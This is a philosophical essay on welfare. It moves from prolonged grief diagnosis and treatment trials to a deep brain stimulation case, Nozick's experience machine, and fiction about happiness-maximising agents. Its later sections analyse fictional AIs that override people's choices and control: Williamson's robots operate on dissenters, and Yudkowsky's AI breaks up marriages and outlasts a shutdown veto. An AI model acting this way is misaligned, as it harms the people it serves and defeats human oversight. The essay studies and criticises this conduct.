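If treatment works mainly for severe and lasting grief, someone has to decide which grief qualifies. Psychiatrists have called it pathological grief, complicated grief and, more recently, prolonged grief disorder. NHS Scotland's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* (2025) traces the newest name to the World Health Organization's official classification of the disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR both now define it.

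Both start from the same core. The person longs intensely for someone who has died, or is preoccupied with them, and this persists and disables her. They differ mainly in how long she must have been grieving and in how exactly they specify the other symptoms:

| | ICD-11 | DSM-5-TR |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time since the death | More than 6 months | 12 months for adults, 6 for children and adolescents |
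| Core symptom | Persistent, pervasive longing or preoccupation | Intense yearning or preoccupation nearly every day for at least the last month |
| Other symptoms | Intense emotional pain, such as guilt, anger, numbness or difficulty accepting the death | At least three of eight, including disbelief, avoiding reminders, numbness, loneliness and feeling that part of oneself has died |
| Effect on life | Significant impairment | Significant distress or impairment |
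| Comparison with others | Clearly exceeds the norms of the person's society, culture or religion | The same |

A widow still disabled by grief eight months after her husband's death could therefore have the disorder according to the first manual but not yet according to the second. Nothing that happens to her in the twelfth month explains the difference. With a later threshold, fewer people who are about to recover receive a mistaken diagnosis, but people who are not going to recover wait longer for a correct one.

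Estimates of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder vary widely. Bonanno and Lilienfeld put severe reactions at 10–15% of bereaved people. *The efficacy of psychotherapeutic interventions for prolonged grief disorder* (2025) gives a range from 9.8% to 34.3%, and links the disorder especially to sudden or traumatic deaths. Telaar (2023), in *Predictors of client satisfaction with bereavement counselling*, describes a broad consensus that about 60% of bereaved people manage with family and friends, and that the other 40% may need some form of support. That figure is compatible with the lower estimates above, because people may need support without having the disorder.

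Psychiatrists had already argued over a similar boundary, between grief and depression. Someone can qualify for a diagnosis of major depression after two weeks of symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of appetite, and most new widows have symptoms of this kind. DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual used from 1994, therefore contained a "bereavement exclusion". Under this rule, doctors were not supposed to diagnose depression in the first two months after a death unless there were signs of something worse, such as suicidal thoughts, a morbid sense of worthlessness or severe slowing of movement. DSM-5 replaced the exclusion in 2013 with a note that doctors should use their judgement.

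Supporters of the change, including the psychiatrists Sidney Zisook and Kenneth Kendler, argued that depression after a death looks much like depression after a divorce or the loss of a job, which the manual had never excluded from diagnosis. They feared that a suicidal widower might go untreated because his doctor thought his state was natural. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield accepted the similarity but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if brief, understandable depression after a death is not a disorder, neither is brief, understandable depression after a divorce, so the manual should have widened the exclusion. Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, warned that doctors would give pills to people who were simply grieving.

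Each side worried about a real risk. The old rule addressed both risks to some extent, since it made an exception for suicidal patients, but it depended on doctors remembering that exception. Removing the rule also creates a problem, because a busy doctor who counts symptoms in the third week will find many and could mistake ordinary grief for a disorder.

### Treatments for prolonged grief

The psychiatrist Katherine Shear developed the best-known treatment for prolonged grief, which usually takes about 16 sessions. The patient tells the story of the death with her eyes closed and listens to a recording of it between sessions. She gradually returns to places she has been avoiding. She also holds an imagined conversation with the dead person, speaking for both of them, and makes plans for her own future.

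Shear and colleagues (2005) compared this with interpersonal psychotherapy, an established treatment for depression, in 95 people with complicated grief. Substantial improvement occurred in 51% of those who had the grief therapy and 28% of the others, or roughly one extra person for every four treated. In a second trial, published in 2014 and involving 151 older adults, the rates were 71% and 32%. Since both groups in each trial had regular sessions with a therapist, attention and sympathy alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

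Why grief treatment works is less certain. Lechner Meischner (2022), in *Change in avoidance and negative grief related cognitions mediates treatment outcome*, found that older adults who came to avoid fewer reminders and have fewer negative thoughts about their grief also had better outcomes. The study could not establish which changed first, so recovery may instead have made reminders easier to bear.

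Shear's largest trial, published in 2016, tested an antidepressant as well. It randomly assigned 395 people with complicated grief to one of four groups. The proportion who were much improved in each was as follows:

| | Without grief therapy | With grief therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 55% | 83% |
| Citalopram, an antidepressant | 69% | 84% |

Adding grief therapy to the placebo raised the response rate by 28 percentage points. Adding citalopram to the therapy made almost no difference to grief, though it did reduce symptoms of depression. Citalopram alone did somewhat better than the placebo, but the difference could have been due to chance. Suicidal thoughts declined more among people who had the therapy.

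No trial has come closer to testing Menand's pill, and the drug did not do what he imagined. A drug that relieves depression doesn't necessarily relieve longing for a particular person, which fits Jennifer Church's suspicion that longing is so closely bound up with love that a drug can't isolate it. The trial can't show that no drug ever could. More than half the people who had only a placebo and regular appointments also improved, even though most had been grieving for a long time. A diagnosis of prolonged grief therefore doesn't mean that someone will never get better without specialised treatment.

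Another drug, naltrexone, is being considered as a way to reduce the longing itself. It blocks opioid receptors, and doctors use it to treat dependence on alcohol and opioids. Gang and colleagues (2021) published the protocol for a randomised trial of naltrexone in prolonged grief. The trial is based on the theory that yearning for a dead person resembles craving, and that reminders of the person sustain the craving by activating the brain's reward system. The protocol describes how the researchers planned to test this theory but provides no evidence on whether it is right.

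Critics including Kara Thieleman and Joanne Cacciatore objected that the receptors naltrexone acts on also seem to be involved in feeling close to living people. If they are right, a widow who took the drug might miss her husband less but also feel less attached to her sister. A trial could detect this only if it measured participants' other relationships as well as their grief. This is less of a concern with grief therapy, since it asks the patient to remember the dead person in detail and talk to him.

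### Whether the diagnosis makes love an illness

Many people object to the diagnosis without disputing the trial results. They think that a widow's longing for her husband is part of her love for him, and that counting it as a symptom mistakes love for a disease. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist whose wife had recently died, wrote about his own grief in *The Lancet* in 2012 and warned psychiatry against taking over an ordinary and meaningful part of life. Some of the DSM-5-TR symptoms resemble lines from an elegy, such as the feeling that part of oneself has died, and a widow who reports this may be describing her marriage accurately.

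Defenders of the diagnosis such as Shear and Holly Prigerson, who developed an early questionnaire for complicated grief, reply that nobody is diagnosed merely for loving or missing someone. A widow who talks to her husband's photograph every morning and then goes to work does not meet the criteria, even if she does this for years. The diagnosis is for a person who cannot work, look after her children or enter the room where he died. They add that recognising the disorder makes treatment easier to get, and that many people with severe grief say they would be relieved to learn that their condition has a name.

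The reply largely succeeds, because grief can be fitting and still do harm, as it may for a recent widow with children to look after. On this account, whether a widow's grief is a disorder depends on how it affects her life, and calling it a disorder doesn't imply that it is an unfitting response to her husband's death.

It doesn't succeed completely, because DSM-5-TR accepts significant distress as an alternative to impairment, and a widow may think severe distress at his loss is what her husband deserves. The requirement that grief exceed the norms of her culture protects people whose religion or community expects long mourning, but it also implies that a widow could acquire a disorder by moving to a town where people expect her to get over it sooner. Her suffering and any benefit from treatment would be the same in both places.

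A diagnosis also need not lead to treatment. A widow who understands what therapy could do for her may refuse it, as she might refuse Menand's pill, unless she is in danger or has lost the capacity to decide. Her doctor could offer therapy again in six months.

### What waiting tells and what it costs

The trials suggest waiting to see who recovers and treating the rest, because nobody knows at the start who needs treatment. The Stoics also advised delay, but their reason was that treatment works better later. On the trials' reasoning, it may work just as well at the start.

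Suppose, with invented numbers, that two widows each begin with distress of 10 units a month. It fades exponentially in both, with a time constant of 6 months for Anna and 60 months for Beth, so that after *t* months their distress is

Anna: 10*e*^(−*t*/6)  Beth: 10*e*^(−*t*/60).

| Months since the death | Anna's distress | Beth's distress | What Beth has suffered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
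| 1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 29 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 57 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 109 |

At the funeral the two are indistinguishable. After a month they are 1.3 units apart, a difference that one bad weekend could hide. After six months the difference is obvious, but by then Beth has suffered about 57 units of distress. Waiting the full year that DSM-5-TR requires adds another 52 units and makes the difference only slightly clearer. Three months might be long enough to tell the two apart if the questionnaire is a good one, and Beth would suffer 29 units in that time.

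Waiting could add at most 57 units to Beth's distress, since no real treatment would have removed all of it. Suppose that treatment halves the remaining distress and imposes a burden of *c* units on each recipient, covering the time, the unpleasantness and the risk of backfiring. Without treatment, Anna would suffer 60 units in total and Beth 600. Treating both at the start prevents 330 units of distress and imposes a burden of 2*c*. Waiting six months and treating only Beth prevents about 271 units, half of the 543 she still has ahead of her, and imposes a burden of *c*. Waiting is better if *c* is more than about 59.

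With one Beth among nine Annas, which is nearer the usual estimates for prolonged grief, treating everyone saves 570 minus 10*c*, while waiting still saves 271 minus *c*. Waiting is now better if *c* is more than about 33. When lasting grief is rarer, immediate treatment burdens more people for each one it helps.

The comparison changes if somebody can recognise Beth sooner. Doctors might screen her with a questionnaire in the first weeks, but the National Coalition for Hospice and Palliative Care's *AHRQ* reports that a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found too little evidence to say how accurate such screening is or whether it does any harm. If Beth was deeply unhappy for years before the death, or still hasn't recovered from an earlier one, her doctor may not know, but she could say so in the first week and ask for help then, without waiting for a diagnosis.

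The example also assumes that distress fades smoothly and that both women get through the six months safely. A widow who stops eating or thinks about killing herself could die while waiting. In *La psicoterapia mejoró síntomas de duelo y depresión*, a commentary on the 2026 review, Gimbatti (2026), a palliative care doctor in Buenos Aires, recommends that family doctors keep in touch with bereaved patients and avoid medicalising normal grief. She lists suicidal thoughts, major depression, marked isolation and lasting incapacity as warning signs to look for in the meantime.

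## A patient who asked his doctors for more happiness

The antidepressant in Shear's largest trial did little for grief, but deep brain stimulation can change mood far more directly. A surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery near the collarbone. Doctors use the technique mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and occasionally for severe psychiatric disorders that other treatments have not relieved. One psychiatric patient asked for a higher setting because it made him happier, and his doctor refused.

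Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012) asked in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* what limits there should be on happiness from an electrode. The science writer Lone Frank tells their patient's story in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from her book on brain stimulation.

### The settings and the request

The patient was a 33-year-old German man with generalised anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts and repetitive rituals. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already eased his symptoms. When he went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate how he felt at each one from 1 to 10.

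| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10, "like being high on drugs" | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both counts and would not drain the $5,000 battery too quickly. The next day he said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, and asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The man gave in and agreed to return for check-ups, but soon stopped coming.

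This explanation addresses a bigger request than the one he made. He had asked to be a little happier for some weeks, and a setting slightly above 3 volts might have been enough. Still, the ratings justify some caution. His happiness rating rose from 3 to 10 between 2 and 4 volts, and one more volt brought back most of his anxiety, so a small adjustment could have had a large effect.

### How a current can lift mood

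The nucleus accumbens is part of the brain's reward system, which is involved in pleasure, motivation and addiction. Good news normally affects this system through perception and thought. An electrode changes the system's activity directly, so a person's mood can rise even when nothing good has happened.

The timing supports this explanation. According to *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, patients' moods often improve within minutes or hours, whereas their obsessions and compulsions usually take days or weeks to improve after doctors find the right settings. The early improvement in mood therefore can't simply be relief from those symptoms. Researchers do not know exactly what causes it.

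Stimulating other regions can also change mood. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating an area of the cortex that is active during sadness. Her first patient suddenly felt a great calm and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. When the team turned off the current, the feeling vanished.

### What the theories of welfare imply

A hedonist has no objection in principle to happiness produced by a battery-powered device. Synofzik's point about mood swings could persuade a hedonist only as a prediction that a steadily higher mood would dull the man's enjoyment of good events and leave him with less pleasure overall. Nobody had good evidence for or against that prediction.

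The man wanted a higher setting, so on the simplest preference theory he would have benefited from getting it. But an electrode in the reward system might create the desire that it then satisfies. Mayberg warns that patients with electrodes there will demand more and more current. Nautilus describes a similar case from 1986, in which a woman with chronic pain had an electrode in a different region, the thalamus, and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She neglected her hygiene, lost interest in her husband and children, gave herself an irregular heartbeat several times, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. After two years her family pressed her to get help. At each moment she may have been doing what she most wanted, but few people would choose that life in advance. This is only one case, and the Tübingen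 patient could not adjust his device himself.

An informed preference required knowing how several weeks at a higher setting would affect his work, relationships and judgement. He knew only how 4 volts felt for a short time, and his doctors could not tell him the rest. The best way to find out was probably a short, closely supervised trial. Synofzik and colleagues argue that doctors should examine how a raised mood affects each part of a particular patient's life, because a beneficial lift can turn into mania or its milder form, hypomania.

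The treatment may also change the person who evaluates it. Some philosophers hold that a change of personality is authentic only if the person approved of it beforehand, while others think later approval is enough. Stimulation has an advantage over an irreversible treatment, because doctors can turn it down and ask the patient again. If he wants more current at both settings, the electrode is less likely to be causing the wish. If his answers differ, someone has to decide which one counts. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of debate, reports that some writers want doctors to respect the patient's wishes both before and after stimulation.

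### Whether happiness is a doctor's business

The Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys faced a harder case. A young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder still had her compulsions after the operation, but she suddenly felt very happy at one setting of the device and begged him to leave it there. Denys turned it off and told her, "My job is to rid you of your complaints, not to make you happy."

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, broadly defends Denys but finds his reason incomplete. Whether medicine aims at happiness depends on what health is:

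- If health is normal functioning for the species, making the woman happy without reducing her compulsions is not treatment.
- If health is the ability to achieve one's vital goals, as the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt proposes, and happiness is one of her goals, the electrode may have made her healthier.
- If health is complete physical, mental and social well-being, as the World Health Organization defines it, almost anything that improves a life counts as medicine.

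Schermer therefore adds other reasons for limits. Surgeons' time is scarce, doctors have no special knowledge of how people should live, and a doctor may be allowed to provide something without being obliged to. The argument from scarcity is weak in both cases because the surgeon had already operated and changing a setting takes little time, although a higher voltage drains the battery sooner.

Schermer also doubts that the woman was better off. She adopts the philosopher L. W. Sumner's theory that welfare is informed satisfaction with one's life, based on one's own values. She thinks a woman who knew that the electrode caused her mood, and that her compulsions remained, would probably conclude that her life had not improved. But the woman asked Denys to keep the settings, so she evidently knew where the feeling came from, and she almost certainly noticed her compulsions. Schermer concedes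 that if such a patient still judges her life better with the stimulation, it is better for her.

Mayberg shares Denys's view of the doctor's job. She says she brings patients from minus 10 to 0, and what they do from there is up to them. Thomas Schlaepfer, one of the three who published the Tübingen case, thinks the central symptom of depression is an inability to feel pleasure. If he is right, restoring pleasure is treatment, and doctors have to decide how much pleasure is normal.

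Synofzik and colleagues find no convincing objection in principle to stimulating the brains of healthy people who want to be happier. They object only that the benefits are unproven, the risks severe and the costs high. *Researchers' Ethical Concerns About Using Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Enhancement* describes interviews with 23 researchers who work on devices that adjust to brain activity. Most (70%) expected enhancement to become technically feasible, but all 23 thought that nobody should consider it yet.

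### Whether the refusal was paternalistic

Synofzik and his co-authors wrote that doctors have no duty to go beyond established therapeutic levels at a patient's request, and that patients do not set their own pacemakers. Frank answers that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on his own mood. This is Mill's argument from knowledge, and it gives good reason to trust the man about how he felt, but less reason to think he would notice if his judgement was getting worse.

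Synofzik had mixed motives for refusing, and Dworkin's definition of paternalism excludes such cases. Synofzik told the man that constant rapture might be bad for him, which is a paternalistic reason, but the limits of a doctor's duty would be a reason to refuse even if more voltage were harmless. The man also gave in, which could count as consent, though his agreement means little when only a doctor could change the setting.

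It is also unclear whether the refusal interfered with him. Schermer argues that autonomy protects patients from unwanted treatment but does not entitle them to whatever they ask for. That seems right for a stranger who wants an operation, but less so for a man who already has the device implanted and depends on specialists to adjust it. If he could easily go to another doctor, Synofzik had only declined to help, but otherwise Synofzik was in effect deciding what his mood would be.

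By the same definition, Denys's refusal was probably not paternalistic, even though his patient lost more by it. He said that her happiness was not his job, and did not claim that unhappiness would be good for her.

Later cases give doctors a reason to be careful. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* summarises studies in which some patients became hypomanic, usually for a few days, and one became fully manic. These states ended after doctors adjusted the stimulation settings. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* lists a study in which two of four patients had hypomanic episodes and another in which three of eight did. These groups are too small to give a reliable rate. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* says that hypomania can bring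 impulsiveness and poor social judgement. It isn't always pleasant, either. One patient described in *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* became markedly irritable as well as hypomanic. Changing the settings ended both problems, but he found the new settings less effective for his disorder.

These effects are usually reversible, so a supervised trial would have been safer than the word "mania" suggests. But it would have depended on the man coming back to have the device adjusted, and he stopped attending appointments even when it was set to 3 volts.

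### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick used a thought experiment to ask whether it would matter if a person's happiness had nothing to do with what was happening in her life. In his 1989 version, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would stay in it for the rest of your life and forget having plugged in. The machine never fails, and since anyone else can use one too, nobody needs you to stay behind.

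The argument against hedonism goes as follows:

1. If only experience matters to welfare, life in the machine is better for you than an ordinary life.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation for their refusal is that living in contact with reality is itself good for people.
4. So experience is not all that matters to welfare.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the third step is an inference to the best explanation, because something can matter to most people without being valuable in itself. Surveys support the second step. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave students Nozick's 1974 version, 66 of 79 preferred reality. But about a third of them had ignored part of the description, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

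De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed instead that the refusals came from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. He reversed the choice by asking 72 American students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Of the 24 told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, only 3 chose to leave. Those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco divided about evenly, as did those told nothing about their real lives. In a further version, which added only that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. If people valued reality as highly as Nozick supposed, more should have wanted to leave.

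The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's groups were small and that his reversal changed more than the starting point. Someone who leaves the machine loses every friend and relative she has known, and wanting to keep them is hardly a bias. Weijers accepts that this loss exaggerates the effect but thinks some status quo bias remains.

Weijers then tried to remove the bias. He asked students about a stranger, Boris, who discovers that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither is his status quo. About 44% favoured reality, 40 points fewer than in Nozick's version. Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to balancing the status quo. Weijers concludes that the improved version gives no strong evidence for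 or against theories on which only experience matters.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion as another possible cause of the refusals. The experiments weaken one argument against hedonism by suggesting that people also care about things that are neither pleasure nor contact with reality, such as keeping the life and friends they have. But they do not vindicate hedonism. Half of the students offered a rich artist's life in Monaco turned it down, and they probably did not expect to enjoy it less than student life.

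### A widow offered the same relief

The widow's choice differs from Nozick's in two ways that make relief easier to accept. First, he asked readers to compare the machine with an average life, not a miserable one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with chronic pain or depression might reasonably plug in. Second, the machine would deceive her, because she could spend her days with a simulated husband and believe he was alive. An electrode that lifted her mood would leave her knowing he was dead and why she felt better. If she would refuse the machine only because she wants to live in the real world, she has no reason to refuse the electrode.

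Schermer thinks Nozick's objection to the experience machine may be even stronger against stimulation, because stimulation supplies a feeling without any experience of doing or achieving something. She describes a view on which happiness should have a reason and not merely a cause. The complaint here is that the happiness is unfitting, not that the person is deceived, and someone could reject the machine because it deceives people without sharing that complaint.

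De Brigard's reversal can also be applied to the widow. Suppose she agreed to stimulation after the funeral and has felt well for a year. Would she now turn it off to grieve? A widow who would refuse both to start stimulation and to stop it may just be attached to whatever state she is in, or she may have a good reason each time. She might want to mourn at the funeral, and a year later she might have a job and new friends that she could lose if the grief returned.

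In Weijers's study, students were more willing to put Boris, a stranger, in the machine than to enter it themselves. They may have judged his interests more clearly because they were not afraid for themselves, or they may have thought about his comfort and overlooked the other things he cared about. A relative who chooses relief for the widow could be making either kind of judgement, and might not know which.

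## Fictional machines that maximise happiness

A patient can argue with a doctor, or stop going to appointments as the man in Tübingen did. Science fiction writers have imagined agents that nobody can refuse and are far better than any doctor at changing how people feel. Three of their stories work as thought experiments about welfare. All three disturb many readers, but each author changes several things at once, so it takes some work to identify what readers object to.

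### Robots that count unhappiness as harm

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots take over a town. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do everyone's work and stop people from doing anything dangerous. Anyone who stays unhappy gets drugs or brain surgery.

Sledge invented the robots after a discovery of his led to a war that destroyed his home planet. He built them so that nobody, including him, could interfere with them. After he tries to stop them, they operate on him, and he wakes up contented, with no memory of having invented them. His landlord, Underhill, sees the result and hurriedly assures the robots that he himself is perfectly happy.

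The robots' duty to guard people from harm becomes a problem only when they count unhappiness as a harm and let this duty override their duty to obey. They then treat every complaint as a symptom. If Underhill told them that he would rather be unhappy than managed, they would take this as a reason to operate on him. By contrast, a widow who refuses treatment for prolonged grief can at least expect her doctor to consider whether she might be right.

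If Sledge is happier for the rest of his life, a hedonist would have to call his operation a success. The robots' care has, however, made Underhill more frightened than he was before they came, and the threat of surgery gives him a strong reason to hide his fear. If the robots rely on what people tell them, they will never learn that he is afraid.

### A marriage ended for the couple's own good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, published the story "Failed Utopia #4-2" in 2009. In it, an AI's programmer wished only for people to be happy and added 107 precautions. The AI must not want to lie or tamper with anyone's mind, so it can't use the methods of Williamson's robots and instead rearranges the world around people.

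The AI has worked out that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as partners designed for them could. It moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere very far away, and creates new partners for both. Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars, young again, near a beautiful woman who has existed for five minutes. His wife Helen and daughter Lisa are safe and will live long, happy lives, but he will not see them for decades, and the AI predicts that Helen will not wait for him. The AI regrets that this news will make him "temporarily unhappy", but expects the human species to be considerably happier after about a week.

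Stephen protests. The AI replies that people's objections are not on its list of prohibitions, because the programmer knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Sunstein and others make the same point against Mill, but it doesn't apply here, because the AI admits that Stephen isn't really mistaken. He wants to keep his promises to Helen, but the AI cares only about his happiness, so it breaks up the marriage. This is hard paternalism, since the AI overrides his choice without claiming to correct an error.

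One precaution does give people a say, by requiring the AI to shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. That happens almost at once, but everything the AI has done stays in place, so this collective veto doesn't help Stephen.

An example with invented numbers shows why the AI accepts his grief. Suppose that he is 10 points less happy every day for a week after losing Helen, and that in his new life he is half a point happier every day than he was before. After 140 days, the new life has made up the 70 points he lost. Because the AI has stopped him ageing, even a gain of a hundredth of a point a day would be enough, since it would make up the loss in 7,000 days, or about 19 years. An agent that only adds up happiness will accept any temporary grief in exchange for any permanent improvement, if people live long enough.

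If only the duration and intensity of grief matter, hedonism has no special objection to causing it, provided that it passes quickly and something better follows. The widow's case did not show this, because her husband was already dead and the only question was what to do about her distress. Stephen's wife is alive, and the AI could send him home. Instead, it causes his grief and then relies on him to recover.

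### Readers who would live there

Yudkowsky meant the story as a warning, but many readers said they would take this world over the present one. Its people don't age or die by violence, and everyone has a devoted partner. One reader remarked that people from the twelfth century would probably pity us too. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky had similarly argued that the early twenty-first century would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin, although Franklin might well agree that life had improved. So Stephen's horror on the first night is weak evidence about how good his life on Mars will be.

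Another reader, commenting five years after the story appeared, argued that if Stephen and Helen care enough about each other's happiness, each should accept the separation, because each knows that the other will be happier. The reader allowed that they might still be angry and want to get back together, and that Stephen could also grieve for Helen, but thought that a man who was pained by his wife's greater happiness would have an odd kind of love for her.

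The argument succeeds against a husband who wants Helen to pine for him, but it assumes that happiness is the only thing Stephen should want for her. Helen made promises too, and the AI didn't ask her either. If Stephen cares about what she wants as well as how she feels, he can object on her behalf even if he knows she will be happy. A man whose wife leaves him for someone who suits her better may eventually be glad for her, but in that case she chose to leave. The argument gives Stephen a reason to make peace with what has happened, but it doesn't justify what the AI did.

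Yudkowsky had replied to the story's defenders in 2009, before anyone made this argument. He wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected that they were just being contrary, and might attack a future he favoured if he described one. But he also said that he would probably press a button that replaced our world with Stephen's, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to build a better AI. That concession removes much of the disagreement, because the defenders were comparing Stephen's world with ours, while Yudkowsky was comparing it with the best that such a powerful AI could have achieved.

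### Four objections to the same act

The AI's plan faces at least four objections: nobody has consented to it, it breaks attachments, it supplies artificial substitutes, and it passes over a better option. Changing one feature of the story at a time shows how much each objection matters. A reader suggested the third variation below.

| Change to the story | Objection it removes | What Stephen could still say |
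|---|---|---|
| The AI moves only couples who both agree | No consent | Little for himself, but Lisa did not agree to lose a parent |
| It moves only people who have nobody to miss | Broken attachments | It should have asked me |
| It matches people with other human beings who suit them better | Artificial substitutes | I have lost Helen, and it should have asked me |
| No other plan would make people's lives go better | A better option left unchosen | Everything else |

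Asking first makes the largest difference. If Stephen and Helen had both chosen new partners, their separation would be sad but ordinary. They could consent and still lose something valuable, but Stephen would have much less to complain about.

The objection about attachments depends on the theory of welfare. A preference theorist will say that Stephen is worse off in one important respect for as long as he wants Helen back. If he stops wanting her, the loss is harder to describe in terms of preferences, unless his earlier desires about the shape of his whole life still count. One reader, Z. M. Davis, was most horrified that by the time the men and women can build spacecraft, they will be too happy to want to reunite. The AI never alters Stephen's mind directly, but it has designed every feature of his surroundings, so his later approval would be only slightly better evidence than the gratitude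 of a widow whose feelings a drug had changed.

The partner's artificial origin seems to matter less to Stephen's welfare than one might first think. She is conscious and has feelings, and Stephen knows where she came from, whereas Nozick's experience machine deceives its users. Some readers said they could never love someone who was made to suit them. The woman has a stronger complaint than Stephen does, because the AI created her to want a man who is horrified to see her.

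The complaint that the AI had a better option is a complaint about Stephen, who programmed it. The AI could have stopped ageing and violence and left every marriage alone. It tells Stephen that it knows exactly how people would have wanted him to program it, but it has no desire to act on that knowledge. A machine that aimed to satisfy people's values, like the fictional CelestAI, would at least have a reason to act on it.

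### Aliens who offer to remove pain

*Three Worlds Collide*, a novella Yudkowsky published the same year, has aliens instead of a machine. He wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. A human spaceship meets two other species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious, and think this is right. The Superhappies find any suffering intolerable.

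In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies propose a compromise. Humans and Babyeaters must give up "bodily pain, embarrassment, and romantic troubles". The Babyeaters will eat their young only before the young become conscious, and the other two species will do the same to compensate them. In return for what humans lose, the Superhappies will acquire a sense of humour and learn to make art that humans like and to enjoy more complex pleasures. Grief is not on the list of what humans must give up, though a widow's longing for her husband might count as a romantic trouble.

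The Superhappies are much fairer than Stephen's AI, because they explain their plan and offer to change themselves too. But they say "must", and one of the crew doubts that humans are free to refuse. The human commander is inclined to accept. In one of the story's two endings, other members of the crew overrule him and blow up a star to cut the aliens off from Earth, although some fifteen billion people live nearby and most have no time to escape.

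The aliens have a good argument about consent. Adults may keep their pain for abstract reasons, but their children never made that choice, as a reader noted in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a later discussion of the chapter. Mill's defence of people's own way of living applies to adults and doesn't entitle them to impose pain such as toothache on young children. Another reader suggested switching pain off by default and letting people switch it on once they understood what it was for. This would respect adults who wanted it, but someone who had never felt pain would know as little about what they were choosing as the orphan in the monastery.

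Many readers preferred the ending in which humans accept the Superhappies' offer. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the fan wiki All The Tropes, points out that the Superhappies have friends, make discoveries and are eager to meet strangers, so they don't fit the usual picture of perfect happiness as a passive stupor. The story is also an imperfect test of what people think about pain, because the offer includes eating infants, and a reader who rejects it for that reason may not object to losing embarrassment.

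Defenders of the refusal replied that nobody could cut pain out of a human mind and leave the rest intact, so what remained would not be human. If so, their objection is to the premise that the aliens know how to remove only suffering. The commander calls the result something less than human, but still expects people to keep art, stories and love.

### Pearce's abolitionism and the path of courage

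The philosopher David Pearce wants people to do for themselves roughly what the Superhappies propose, and to extend it to every creature that can suffer. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Serious Stories*, another essay from 2009, Pearce argues that nanotechnology and genetic engineering can abolish suffering, and that doing so is morally urgent. He argues that pain and malaise evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread, which is no reason to keep them. He would replace them with "gradients of bliss", so that people would still feel better or worse but never bad.

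Gradients could do much of the work that pain does now. A utility function is a set of numbers that ranks outcomes for an agent choosing between them. If an option leads to outcomes with values *u*ᵢ and probabilities *p*ᵢ, then adding a constant *c* to every outcome gives

Σ*p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ + *c*) = Σ*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *c*.

If the value of every option rises by the same amount, the agent makes the same choices as before. Suppose a woman values an ordinary day with her husband at 2 and a day of grief at −8. Adding 10 to each raises them to 12 and 2. His death would still make each day worth 10 points less to her, so she has as much reason as before to keep him alive, but she no longer has bad days. A hedonist would count this as an enormous improvement.

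Yudkowsky agrees with Pearce that such changes are probably feasible. He points out that human brains have separate circuits for reward and punishment, rather than a single number for both. He also asks whether removing the worst feelings would make the mildest remaining ones feel like agony. He guesses that engineers could prevent this, and notes that he has never heard of people born without a sense of pain finding a lack of pleasure unbearable. Such people have to check themselves for cuts and burns, so any replacement for pain would also have to warn of injury.

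His doubts begin with fiction, because a world without pain seems to contain no stories worth reading, and perhaps people wouldn't want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about. He sees the weakness in this argument. A good story is different from a good life, and few people feel deprived because their own lives lack the dangers found in fiction. Great stories may be tragedies only because humans can feel pain far more intensely than pleasure, in which case that imbalance may be what needs fixing.

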